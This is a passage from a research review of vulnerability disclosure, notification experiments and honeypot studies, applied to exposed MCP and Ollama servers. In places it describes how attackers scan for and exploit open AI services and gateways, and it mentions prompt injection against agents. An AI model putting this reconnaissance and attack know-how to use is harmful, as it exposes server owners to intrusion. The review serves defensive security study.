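Both methods link publication to more attacks, but one links patching a published flaw to fewer attacks and the other to more. After also accounting for the time since publication and patching, the researchers estimated that patching a known flaw reduced attacks by about 31 a day on each decoy. That number is hard to believe, since no group of flaws averaged more than 2.4 attacks a day in any period. With so few attacked flaws, a handful of popular ones could have determined all these estimates.

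The first attack came 40 days after publication on average when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. This fits Granick's point that attackers can study a patch. Publishing a flaw together with its patch is therefore safe only for users who install the patch quickly.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used far more data. According to their summary for the LSE Business Review, they studied 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They matched the alerts to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and compared flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately to the vendor or a security company.

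After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more firms. A firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. Yet the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of alerts from 960 clients of a US security company, found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure.

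Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because defenders protected themselves sooner. Attackers drop a method when it stops working, so an early end suggests that full disclosure sped up defence as well as attack. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Another possibility is that attackers who started early had also run out of targets early and moved on to a newer flaw.

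The total number of attacks doesn't show which policy did less harm, because an alert records an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts under either policy, so the alerts look the same. Without full disclosure, 30% of the targets are still unprotected when the attempts arrive, and 300 attempts succeed. Full disclosure might lead attackers to act earlier, when 40% of the targets are unprotected, and 400 attempts would succeed. Or it might prompt owners to act so quickly that only 25% are still unprotected, and 250 would succeed.

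Full disclosure had a worse effect when many other flaws became public around the same time. Suppose a security team can deal with ten flaws a week. It can respond to a sudden publication at once in a week with eight new flaws, but in a week with thirty, twenty have to wait, and attackers can choose among them. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on busy periods, but even attackers who didn't time their attacks would do better when defenders were slow.

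### Whether attackers would have known anyway

Some attackers in 2002 and 2003 attacked flaws that had not been published. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found 153 cases in which a flaw came under attack during an observation period, and the flaw was still secret in 37 of them. Some of these could be false matches, since an attack pattern written for one flaw may also fit an attack on another.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, partly in response to the debate over whether the US government should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. Secrecy exposes the public to less risk if rivals rarely find the same flaws.

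For the RAND research organisation's report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. CyberScoop reported that the share others had found was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

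*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used records of flaws reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had been reported by two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that project kept poor records of duplicates. For example, a Google researcher and a Finnish company found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, and OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher.

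| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 held by one private group | 2,679 reported to four software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else finds the flaw and makes it public | Someone else reports the flaw, usually before a patch is out |
| Early rate | 0.87% after 90 days | 6.9% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android after one month |
| Main estimate | 5.7% after one year | 12.7% overall |

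The main estimates differ by a factor of about two, but the early rates differ much more. Chrome's rate after one month was about eight times the private group's rate after three months, and Android's was about sixteen times the private group's rate.

Differences in the kind of flaw probably explain much of this gap. A group that collects exploits for long-term use has reason to look for flaws that others will miss. Browser makers receive reports from many people, many of them searching the same code for the same rewards, and several people are likely to report the same easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

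Both figures are likely to underestimate how often anyone else finds a flaw, for different reasons. If a foreign intelligence service found one of the private group's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. In a talk on the research, Ablon said that comparing several private collections would have been ideal, and that the results apply only to similar data. Herr and colleagues could rarely see rediscoveries after the patch, since few people bother to report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed, and criminals do not report flaws at all.

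Estimates of how often bugs are rediscovered also depend on how duplicates are counted. In July 2017, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gave a range of 15% to 20% from the first version of the Harvard study. Slides for a joint panel, Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), put the overall rate at 10.1%. For the study's October revision, Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome records by hand and removed duplicates that came from the same person or from Google's automated testing.

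These rates change the deadline model's result considerably. The illustration used an invented 90% chance that attackers would find the flaw within 90 days. If the true chance is closer to 1%, secrecy does users very little harm during those 90 days, and publishing before a patch exists is much harder to justify. However, the low rediscovery rates for zero-day flaws are weak evidence about open MCP servers, because a missing login is so easy to find.

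### Discovery with AI and negative time to exploit

Herr and colleagues noticed in 2017 that outsiders often found the same flaws in Chrome as Google's fuzzers, which are programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. They counted these cases as real rediscoveries because criminals can also use widely available tools. Language models that search code for flaws are such tools. If many people run similar models on the same program, they should find the same flaws more often than people working by hand did. The 2017 rediscovery rates would then be too low for any flaw that a current model can find.

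The number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose from roughly 21,000 in 2021 to nearly 50,000 in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality*. Recorded Future, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, attributes part of the rise to better reporting, reward programmes and the growing amount of software. It expects AI to add more reports and lengthen defenders' backlog of unassessed flaws.

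Microsoft's monthly security updates for April 2026 were its second largest release ever, but the company said the size did not reflect a significant increase in discoveries by AI. It credited one flaw to a researcher at Anthropic who had used its Claude model. The updates came out soon after Anthropic announced its security programme, Project Glasswing, and vendors need time to check and repair a flaw before releasing a patch. The April count is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws AI went on to find.

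Attackers also use AI to study flaws and plan attacks, though Recorded Future considers the exact effect on their speed hard to measure. The usual measure of that speed is time to exploit, the number of days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack. If someone publishes a flaw on 11 March and the first known attack is on 15 March, the time to exploit is four days. If investigators later discover an attack from 1 March, it becomes minus ten days. A negative number means attackers were using the flaw before it was public.

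The average time to exploit can be negative even when most attacks come after publication. For example, if five flaws have times to exploit of −90, −5, 1, 3 and 6 days, attackers used three of them only after publication. The mean is still −17 days, because attackers used one flaw 90 days before it was published, while the median is one day. Anyone using such figures to judge a disclosure policy needs to know whether they are means or medians, and whether they measure time from the publication of the flaw, its CVE entry or the patch.

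Recorded Future reports that the security company VulnCheck found attackers had used nearly 29% of the known exploited vulnerabilities of 2025 on or before the day their CVE entries were published, a slightly higher share than in 2024. The CVE entry cannot have caused the first attack on any of these flaws, unless it came out earlier the same day. It could still have helped later attackers. For example, a spy agency might use a flaw against three targets in January, and criminals might use it against thousands after it becomes public in March.

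For the other 71% or so, the first known attack came after the CVE entry, so publication may have helped attackers, although some of them could have learned of the flaw from the patch or found it independently. Some trackers now put the median time to exploit at hours instead of days. The honeypots of 2002 and 2003 recorded average delays of 16 and 40 days. These figures come from different kinds of data, so their ratio would not measure how much faster attackers have become. But vendors can no longer count on their customers having two weeks to install a patch.

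These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Recorded Future identified 446 vulnerabilities under active attack in 2025, compared with nearly 50,000 disclosed that year. Attackers look for flaws that they can exploit reliably, that are easy to reach and that are present in widely used software. They may never use a typical newly published flaw, even if they exploit the most useful ones within hours.

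AI changes the argument about timing in two ways. If it makes attackers more likely to find a flaw themselves, keeping the flaw secret for a long time protects users less, which favours a shorter protected period. If it also lets attackers turn a published description into a working attack within hours, releasing technical details before a patch exists does more damage than it used to. A researcher could respond to both by giving the vendor less time but withholding the details until users have had a chance to patch. This only works if the vendor can meet the shorter deadline, and a vendor with a hundred new reports may not, however hard the researcher pushes. Mitra and Ransbotham's results suggest that attackers benefit most from publication when defenders are this busy.

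Anthropic and OpenAI initially limited who could use the models they presented as unusually powerful for cyber defence. An independent evaluation of Anthropic's model, Mythos, had found significant improvements in simulated multi-step attacks. If defenders get such a model first, they can find and repair some flaws before attackers have a comparable one. This advantage lasts only until attackers get similar models, and it does not help users whose vendor lacks early access.

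### From single flaws to population figures

These records all concern individual flaws in named products. The estimates depend on each flaw having a vendor that could patch it and a date on which it became public. A prevalence figure such as Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% has a publication date but no single vendor to issue a patch. Thousands of owners would each have to change a setting, so nobody can say that publishing the figure made a patch two and a half times as likely.

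The attack data have a similar gap. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recognised attacks by their patterns, and Mitra and Ransbotham linked alerts to particular vulnerabilities. An intruder who connects to an MCP server that requires no login may send the same request as a legitimate user, so a system that looks for known attack patterns could miss the intrusion. A missing login also has no patch, so attackers cannot use the shortcut that seems to have brought the first attack forward from 40 days to 16.

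Another reason flaws in hosted agents are hard to study this way is that those vendors fix quietly never enter the records. Prompt injection is even harder to study because it has no complete fix and therefore no patch date. A survival model would treat it as unpatched throughout the study.

To measure the effect of a prevalence figure, researchers would have to count exposed servers and attacks on them before and after publication, and compare the counts with those for a similar group of servers that the publication did not cover.

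## Notification experiments: what system owners do with scan results

Researchers can count vulnerable servers repeatedly because scanning the internet now costs little. A scanner sends a small request to each address, usually in random order, and notes which ones answer. It then sends those addresses another request, which vulnerable and safe systems answer differently. The older address space, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, but scanning a random 1% is enough to estimate how common a widespread weakness is. Repeating the scan every few hours shows how quickly owners fix their systems.

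A scan also produces a list of vulnerable addresses, so the researchers can warn the owners privately. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) treats this as a different task from disclosure to a vendor, and harder in one respect, because the finder has to look up contact details for a great many people. In most notification experiments, researchers write to a random group of owners, leave the rest for later, and compare how many in each group repair their systems.

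### Testing systems without attacking them

Testing for a vulnerability can come close to exploiting it. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw disclosed in April 2014, let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) tested for it with an empty request. Vulnerable servers replied with meaningless padding and patched ones ignored the request, so the researchers never read private data. Heartbleed scans crashed some Hewlett-Packard devices, but nobody reported that this team's scans had done so.

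In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues checked for two WordPress flaws by downloading a public file and comparing it with the known vulnerable version. They left out more dangerous kinds of flaw, which they could not confirm without interfering with the site. Prompt injection poses the same problem, because the direct way to test a stranger's agent is to try to trick it. A scanner looking for MCP servers that don't require a login can at least stop once a server accepts the connection.

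Careful scanning teams also identify themselves. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes a team that stated its purpose in the public records for its scanning machines, explained the project on a website and excluded anyone who asked. A hosting company still threatened to sue the university on the second day of the WordPress campaign. Other hosting companies told customers to fix their sites quickly or have them taken down, so a well-meant warning could have left a small business without a website.

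Scans can also miss vulnerable systems. The Heartbleed scanner recorded a server as safe if the test timed out, and Durumeric and colleagues estimated that it therefore missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. A prevalence figure from a single scan would have been too low. For the notification experiment, they counted a server as repaired only if it looked safe in repeated scans.

### Heartbleed

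Google patched its own servers on 21 March 2014, the day one of its engineers found Heartbleed. OpenSSL released a patch and a public advisory on 7 April, after learning that the Finnish company Codenomicon had also found the flaw. A few companies, such as Cloudflare, had early warning, but Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw when the public did.

Nobody had scanned for Heartbleed before it became public, so Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate how many sites it had affected. Among the million most popular websites, 60% of those that offered encrypted connections (HTTPS) supported the feature containing the flaw, and 91% of these ran web server software known to be affected. Together these figures give an upper limit of about 55% of HTTPS sites. A similar calculation from an older survey gives a lower limit of 24%. Codenomicon had suggested 66%, but that was the market share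 of two affected web servers.

The largest sites reacted quickly. At least 44 of the 100 most popular had been vulnerable, and only five still were 22 hours after disclosure. After two days, 11.5% of the HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable, as were about 6% of all HTTPS servers on IPv4 addresses (about two million machines). Repairs slowed sharply after about two weeks, and on 4 June, 3.1% of the top-million sites and 1.9% of the IPv4 servers were still vulnerable.

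A few companies had a large influence on these figures. Ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable servers but less than 9% of all HTTPS servers. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because several hosting companies patched their machines. Anyone who had published a prevalence figure on 21 April could easily have thought that publication caused the drop.

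Many owners also patched their servers without replacing their certificates. An attacker who had copied a server's encryption key could keep using it after the patch, so owners needed a new key and a new certificate for it. In the month after 9 April, owners patched 73% of the vulnerable servers, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection against an attacker who had copied that key.

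Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research institutions and a honeypot to find out when attacks began. They found no attempts before 7 April, although the recordings covered only certain periods. The first attempt came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure, from a computer at the University of Latvia. This suggests that disclosure set off the mass scanning, but it cannot rule out earlier attacks on a few chosen targets.

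By the end of April the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. Two thirds of the attempts, 3,964, came from a popular service that checks servers for Heartbleed. The traffic does not show whether a given user of the service was an owner checking their own server or an attacker looking for a vulnerable one. Seven sources read data from a total of 12 computers, not counting the honeypot.

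On 24 April, a full scan still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers set aside devices such as printers, which owners often had no way to patch, and addresses registered to two organisations that did not manage the machines, leaving about 150,000. They looked up the email address each network lists for abuse complaints and randomly divided these contacts into two groups. They emailed Group A on 28 April and Group B on 7 May, listing each recipient's vulnerable machines and linking to a repair guide.

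| Time since the messages to Group A | Group A | Group B, not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

*Share of contacts with at least one patched machine.*

After eight days, the share of contacts that had patched at least one machine on their list was 47% higher in the notified group than in Group B, which had not yet been notified. The difference was 12.7 percentage points, or about one extra contact taking action for every eight notified. Because one patched machine was enough, a company with 100 vulnerable machines could count as a success with 99 still exposed. Once Group B was also notified, both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks.

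The messages worked even though Heartbleed had been in the news for three weeks. Seventeen recipients answered a short survey, and all of them had known about the flaw and started repairs before the message came. When explaining why some machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control them directly or that their own scans had missed them. The message identified which machines to look at, which news coverage and overall percentages could not do.

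### Messages that nobody reads

Notifications about less famous flaws achieved much less. In January 2016, Stock and colleagues began a campaign covering 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most of them, 43,865, used WordPress and had publicly known flaws that an update would fix. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most popular sites and had flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported to their owners. They randomly split the sites into five groups and sent no messages about one group. They used a different channel for each of the other four: standard addresses such as "webmaster", the contact in the domain's registration record, the hosting company, or coordinators such as national computer emergency response teams (CERTs).

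Stock and colleagues found that recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%). About 40% of the reports that people read led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the notified applications were still exploitable, compared with 77.1% in the group that received no reports.

The overall average combines very different results for the two kinds of flaw. For the WordPress flaws, 25.8% of notified sites became safe, compared with 23.3% of sites that were not notified, because many owners updated their software anyway. For the unreported flaws, the rates were 12.6% and 2.2%. Notification therefore accounts for about a tenth of the WordPress repairs in the notified groups but more than four fifths of the repairs of unreported flaws. Warnings help most when owners would not otherwise have heard of the problem, as Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession would predict.

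Many notifications were never delivered or never opened. Every email bounced for half of the WordPress sites in the group contacted at standard addresses. The registration records for almost a fifth of sites contained no email address. The five largest hosting companies in the trial, which were responsible for 2,082 of the sites, did not open any reports.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested who should receive vulnerability notifications and what they should contain. The researchers notified operators of industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls that blocked IPv4 traffic but not IPv6, and servers that attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's abuse contact worked best. Two days after the firewall notifications, 9.8% of those emailed directly had begun repairs, compared with 3.1%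 when the report went to a national computer emergency response team (CERT) and 1.4% when US-CERT was supposed to pass it on.

After two weeks, the detailed emails had raised the repair rate to 2.4 times the usual level for firewalls and three times for control systems, but at most 18% of contacts had done anything. Messages about the flooding servers had no significant effect, perhaps because earlier warnings had already reached everyone willing to act. Translating the firewall messages into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective, and some recipients suspected phishing when a US university wrote to them in their own language. Most of the benefit came within days, and repeat messages added nothing.

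In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) tried to find out where messages get lost. They wrote to site owners about WordPress flaws and publicly exposed Git repositories, which hold the history of a site's source code and sometimes passwords. In one group, the email contained an image that let the researchers detect when someone opened the email. Of 1,548 owners of exposed repositories, at least 490 opened the email, 129 of these opened the full report, and 96 of those fixed the problem. Among those who opened only the email, 24% fixed it, compared with 13% of owners who received no message. Counting opened reports, as the 2016 campaign did, therefore misses some people whom the warning helped.

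Spam filters probably stopped many of the emails. Recipients opened about 10% of the emails sent to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% at smaller providers and 45% at Microsoft. The researchers also tried letters, phone calls, social media, web forms and hand-picked email addresses for 364 sites whose owners had not reacted. This took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs, or roughly three hours per repair.

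| Trial | Weakness | Repaired, notified | Repaired, not notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, after eight days | Heartbleed | 39.5% of contacts | 26.8% of contacts |
| Stock and colleagues (2016), after a month | Known WordPress flaws | 25.8% of sites | 23.3% of sites |
| Stock and colleagues (2016), after a month | Unreported flaws in popular sites | 12.6% of sites | 2.2% of sites |
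| Stock and colleagues (2018), after six weeks | Exposed Git repositories | 24.1% of sites | 13.0% of sites |
| Stock and colleagues (2018), after six weeks | Known WordPress flaws | 16.5% of sites | 14.2% of sites |

An MCP server that its owner mistakenly left without a login is more like an exposed repository than an outdated copy of WordPress. The owner has probably not noticed the mistake, no automatic update will fix it, and whoever set up the server is likely to understand the warning. A private message might therefore raise the repair rate by roughly ten percentage points, if the researchers can find out whom to contact.

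### Quarantine, fines and trusted senders

Owners are more likely to act on a message if ignoring it has consequences. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán et al., 2019) studied quarantine, in which an internet provider restricts a customer's connection until the customer fixes the problem. The customer is bound to notice and has a strong reason to act, which overcomes both obstacles in the email trials. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit et al., 2026) cites this research as evidence that quarantine can raise repair rates. But only a company that controls the connection can impose a quarantine, and a mistaken one could shut down a business.

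The threat of a fine also seems to help. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) scanned 1.3 million websites and found that 12.7% had a setting that could break data protection rules. According to Hennig and colleagues, the repair rate ranged from 33.9% to 76.3%, depending on who wrote to the owners, how they described the problem and the medium they used. Letters led to more repairs than emails, and warnings about fines from a university's law group led to more than messages from its computer scientists.

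Hennig and colleagues then tested whether the sender and the wording matter when no fine is involved. They found 581 German websites that attackers had altered to redirect some visitors from search engines to fake pharmacies or casinos. Some owners received no message at first, while the others received one from a university, their hosting company or the German government's CERT. Each message mentioned either technical consequences, damage to the site's reputation or no consequences. Notified owners repaired their sites significantly more often and sooner, but neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. Even after notification, 58% did not repair their sites.

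A law group's warning about a fine gives the owner a new reason to act, while a familiar sender's name only makes the message more believable. This may explain why the sender mattered in one trial but not in the other. Researchers who scan AI agents can rarely threaten a fine, but they could ask hosting companies to suspend dangerous servers.

Notifying whoever can make the repair also helps. *Make notifications great again* (2017) reports slightly better results from contacting the operators of vulnerable nameservers, the machines that translate domain names into addresses, than from asking the operators' customers to complain. Demonstrating the vulnerability on a website did no better than describing it, and few recipients used the demonstration.

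### Why delivered reports stall

Hennig and colleagues interviewed 42 owners who had not repaired their sites. They had received the messages, but many had overlooked them or taken them for spam. Others did not think the problem was relevant to their site, which is understandable when the site looks normal to anyone who visits it directly.

Owners who suspect that a notification is a trick are following ordinary security advice. In the 2018 survey by Stock and colleagues, some recipients had never heard of the university that wrote to them, and others distrusted the link to the report. One recipient searched for the sender online to check that the email was not phishing. A message with the full explanation and instructions for verifying the sender would answer some of these doubts. But a longer message may trigger more spam filters, and one such attempt in the 2016 campaign led to fewer WordPress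 repairs.

Reports can also stall inside hosting companies. In 2025, researchers interviewed 24 providers of shared hosting and web development and examined whether staff knew about such notifications, whether the messages reached them, what the company's service covered and how serious the risk seemed. What the service covers matters because a shared hosting company usually runs the machine while the customer runs the website on it. The company may receive the report but be unable to update the customer's software, and the customer may assume that they are paying the company to handle security. The same could happen with an MCP server on a rented machine.

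Some owners understand a warning and decide not to act. Stock and colleagues contacted 360 owners who had opened a WordPress report but not fixed the flaw, and received 15 replies. Six saw no need to fix it, for example because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others feared that an update would break other parts of the site. A 100% repair rate is therefore not always the right goal.

### Public warnings compared with private messages

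In almost all of these trials, the researchers varied only the private messages. Owners in every group had equal access to any public information about the weakness, so those trials cannot show what a published prevalence figure would add.

Heartbleed provides some indirect evidence that publicity helps. Durumeric and colleagues compared it with a 2008 flaw in the Debian operating system that had also compromised encryption keys, and found that owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster. They thought the publicity had probably helped but could not separate it from other causes. Most of that publicity was about a named flaw with a patch, which is more useful to an owner than data on how common a flaw is.

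A public deadline can make private messages unnecessary. In a 2019 trial on HTTPS misconfigurations, summarised by Hennig and colleagues, between 7% and 34% of notified owners fixed most of the problems studied. But when browsers were about to stop trusting Symantec certificates, about 90% of affected sites replaced theirs within 40 days, whether or not the researchers had written to the owners. Unlike being counted in a bad statistic, missing the deadline would have harmed a site, because its visitors would have seen a security warning.

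Li comes closest to comparing public and private warnings, using records of 760,935 website hijackings. When Google only put a warning beside the site in its search results, 43.4% of sites recovered. When browsers also warned visitors and Google emailed the registered contact, 54.6% did. The rate was over 75% when Google directly messaged owners who had signed up for its tool for website managers. But these owners were probably more attentive to begin with, so the messages may not explain the whole increase. The public warnings also named each site and drove visitors away, which an overall figure for how common vulnerabilities are does not do.

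Li argues that publicising vulnerabilities through papers, websites and the news is slow and often fails because administrators do not realise that their own machines are affected. That is a good reason to notify them privately, but a trial that only follows existing machines for a month would not detect any improvement in default settings that a published prevalence figure brings about.

Li's team made sure that all the affected networks were notified before February 2016, when a separate study reported how common the firewall problem was. This was the responsible choice, but it meant that no owners could have learned of the problem only from the study, so the team missed a chance to measure the effect of publication.

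### What a trial of publication would need

Researchers cannot control who reads a published statistic, so they would have to randomise what they publish. They could group servers by product or hosting company, publish the figures for a random half of the groups and hold back the others for three months. A single overall percentage cannot be randomised this way because it covers every server, so the result would apply more directly to breakdowns than to overall figures.

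Experiments on the effect of publishing figures would also need to vary private messages separately. In an invented example, 13% of owners fix their systems when they receive no message and no figure is published, 15% with only the published figure, 24% with only the message, and 25% with both. Publication then adds two percentage points on its own but only one when owners also receive private messages.

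Such small effects are hard to detect. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual standards, telling 15% from 13% takes about 4,700 vulnerable servers on each side. Randomising whole products takes more, because servers that run the same product tend to be repaired together. If each product has 100 servers and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, to about 28,000 on each side. Zhou and colleagues found only 3,233 open MCP servers. That is enough to detect an increase from 13% to 24%, which takes about 1,100 servers on each side with the same adjustment, but not an increase of two points.

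To measure attacks, researchers could set up honeypots that imitate each product and see whether attacks on them increase after the product's figure is published. They should also check servers that go online after publication, since a safer default setting would show up there first. They should count servers that disappear separately, because they cannot tell from a scan whether the owner fixed the problem, switched the machine off or moved it to another address.

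News coverage could still spoil the comparison. If a report about one product leads owners of other products to check their servers, publication will look less effective than it is. Another team might also publish the figures that the researchers are holding back. A long delay would reduce neither risk and would leave some owners waiting longer for a private warning. Stock's and Li's teams wrote to their unnotified groups after their experiments ended. Researchers testing publication could do the same after a few weeks and still hold back the public figures.

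## Honeypots: what attackers do with exposure information

Attackers could use Censys, or a similar search engine called Shodan, as a continually updated target list. Researchers can test this by setting up identical honeypots, letting the search engines find some and hiding the rest from them. Attacks on the hidden honeypots show how many would have happened anyway, so any extra attacks on the listed ones are the effect of being listed.

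### Listed and hidden decoys

Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud Watching*, ran this experiment on Stanford University's network. Their decoys imitated web pages and two remote login services, SSH and Telnet. The control group was eight addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years, and the researchers blocked the search engines Censys and Shodan from reaching them. Another 18 unused addresses formed six groups of three, one for each pairing of search engine and service. For example, one group let only Censys find its web pages, and another let only Shodan. The last seven addresses had previously hosted a web page that the search engines listed, but the researchers blocked both engines during the experiment.

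The researchers counted traffic as malicious if it tried to log in, get around a login or change the machine. They left out the search engines' own scans.

| Service | Listed by Censys | Listed by Shodan | Listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

*Malicious traffic per hour, as a multiple of the traffic to hidden decoys.*

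The paper reports these ratios instead of attack counts. Its text gives the sevenfold increase for web pages that the search engines currently list, but its table gives it for addresses they had listed in the past. Attackers may keep old search results, but the researchers had used those addresses to scan the internet for years, which could also have drawn attention to them. Not every increase was statistically significant, and with three addresses in a group, a few persistent attackers could change the result.

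Attacks on SSH decoys rose to 2.8 times the usual level when Shodan listed them, so about 64% of those attacks were due to the listing and the rest would have happened anyway. For Telnet decoys on Censys, the listing accounted for only about 38%. Attackers also scan for themselves, but for these services a list of addresses brought considerably more attacks.

Whether more attacks lead to more break-ins depends partly on whether the server has a login. Each extra attempt on an SSH server is another guess at the password, and attackers tried about three times as many different passwords on the listed decoys. On a server without a login, the first attacker to arrive gets in, so a listing mainly makes the break-in happen sooner. Suppose attackers arrive at random, reaching a hidden server once every ten days on average and a listed one four times as often. After five days, they will have reached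 39% of the hidden servers and 86% of the listed ones. After 30 days, they will have reached 95% and nearly 100%.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed copies of Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. Half of the addresses they found were online for five days or fewer. A current list of such addresses could therefore lead attackers to many servers that would otherwise have gone offline before an attacker found them.

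*SIPHON* (2017) describes an earlier experiment with 39 rented cloud servers that passed visitors on to real cameras and other devices in a laboratory. Connections to a server surged in the week after Shodan listed it, compared with the week before, and later declined. But the experiment had no hidden group of servers for comparison, and other scanners could have found the new servers at about the same time, so the listing may not have caused the surge. About 97% of the connections also went to the rented servers' own SSH service, which was unrelated to the laboratory devices.

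### What decoys for AI services recorded

Companies and universities have since set up decoys that imitate AI services. GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these in eleven days by sending harmless questions to find out which models would answer. GreyNoise believed that a professional attacker was building a target list. It attributed a second, much smaller campaign to security researchers or people looking for bug bounties.

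*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, by Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security, describes what some attackers do with such a list. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the traffic on their decoys to an online marketplace that resold access to AI models at discounts of 40% to 60%. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses is in a network range that they link to this marketplace. The two companies may therefore have recorded some of the same operation, and their totals are not independent evidence of the number of attackers.

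In late 2025, GreyNoise set up three decoy MCP servers: one open to everyone, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with a key left exposed. Scanners found all three within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. By the middle of 2026, attackers were using such servers. OffSeq's threat alert *AI-Native security platform* describes an open MCP decoy that researchers ran from May to July. About 1,000 addresses reached it and 596 of them used the protocol, but only 24 went on to exploit the server, for example by running commands or looking for passwords.

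The most detailed public record comes from Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*. They ran four Ollama decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In each place, one decoy gave fixed answers and the other could remember a visitor and answer simple questions. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models. Another 19% prompted a model, mostly with trivial tests such as sums. Only 1.4% were attempts to download, upload, create or delete models, and more than half of these seemed to be tests too. The rest included attempts to install cryptocurrency miners and to read private files.

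Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* covers a wider range of decoys, including AI gateways, which pass requests to several AI models and often hold the keys to all of them. Exploitation made up a larger share of its recorded traffic, and about 3,600 of nearly 10,000 attempts targeted two known flaws.

| Operator | Decoys | Period | Traffic | Probing and exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, Ollama | Not given | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 88% looked for working models |
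| GreyNoise, MCP | Three types | Late 2025 | Not given | No exploitation specific to MCP |
| Cohen and Fogel | Not given | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | No overall split |
| OffSeq | One | May to July 2026 | About 1,000 addresses | 24 addresses exploited the server |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 79% asked only for information |
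| Zenity | Not given | 2026 | Nearly 10,000 attempts | About 3,600 aimed at two known flaws |

The totals are not comparable, because a session can contain many requests and an address can start many sessions. Even similar decoys can receive very different numbers of requests. Elzer and colleagues recorded 156,169 requests on the simpler cloud decoy but 47,134 on its counterpart at the university. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the simpler decoys. A company with one decoy could easily report three times as much activity as another for reasons unrelated to how many people are attacking AI services.

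### Whether attackers would scan anyway

Someone who publishes exposure data can argue that attackers already have it. The best evidence for this is a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry, *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026). It covers 14 days of logs from a small web server that wasn't a decoy and ran no AI services. The server still received about 200 requests for MCP servers, open model servers or the settings and passwords of AI assistants. The MCP requests came from 49 addresses and correctly followed the protocol's opening steps.

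This server was not an MCP server, so nobody could have picked it from an accurate list of them. The scanners must have been trying ordinary web servers to see which ones responded. Zenity found more direct evidence when an attacker accidentally routed a work session through one of its decoys. The session revealed a program for finding exposed AI gateways across the internet, along with its results so far.

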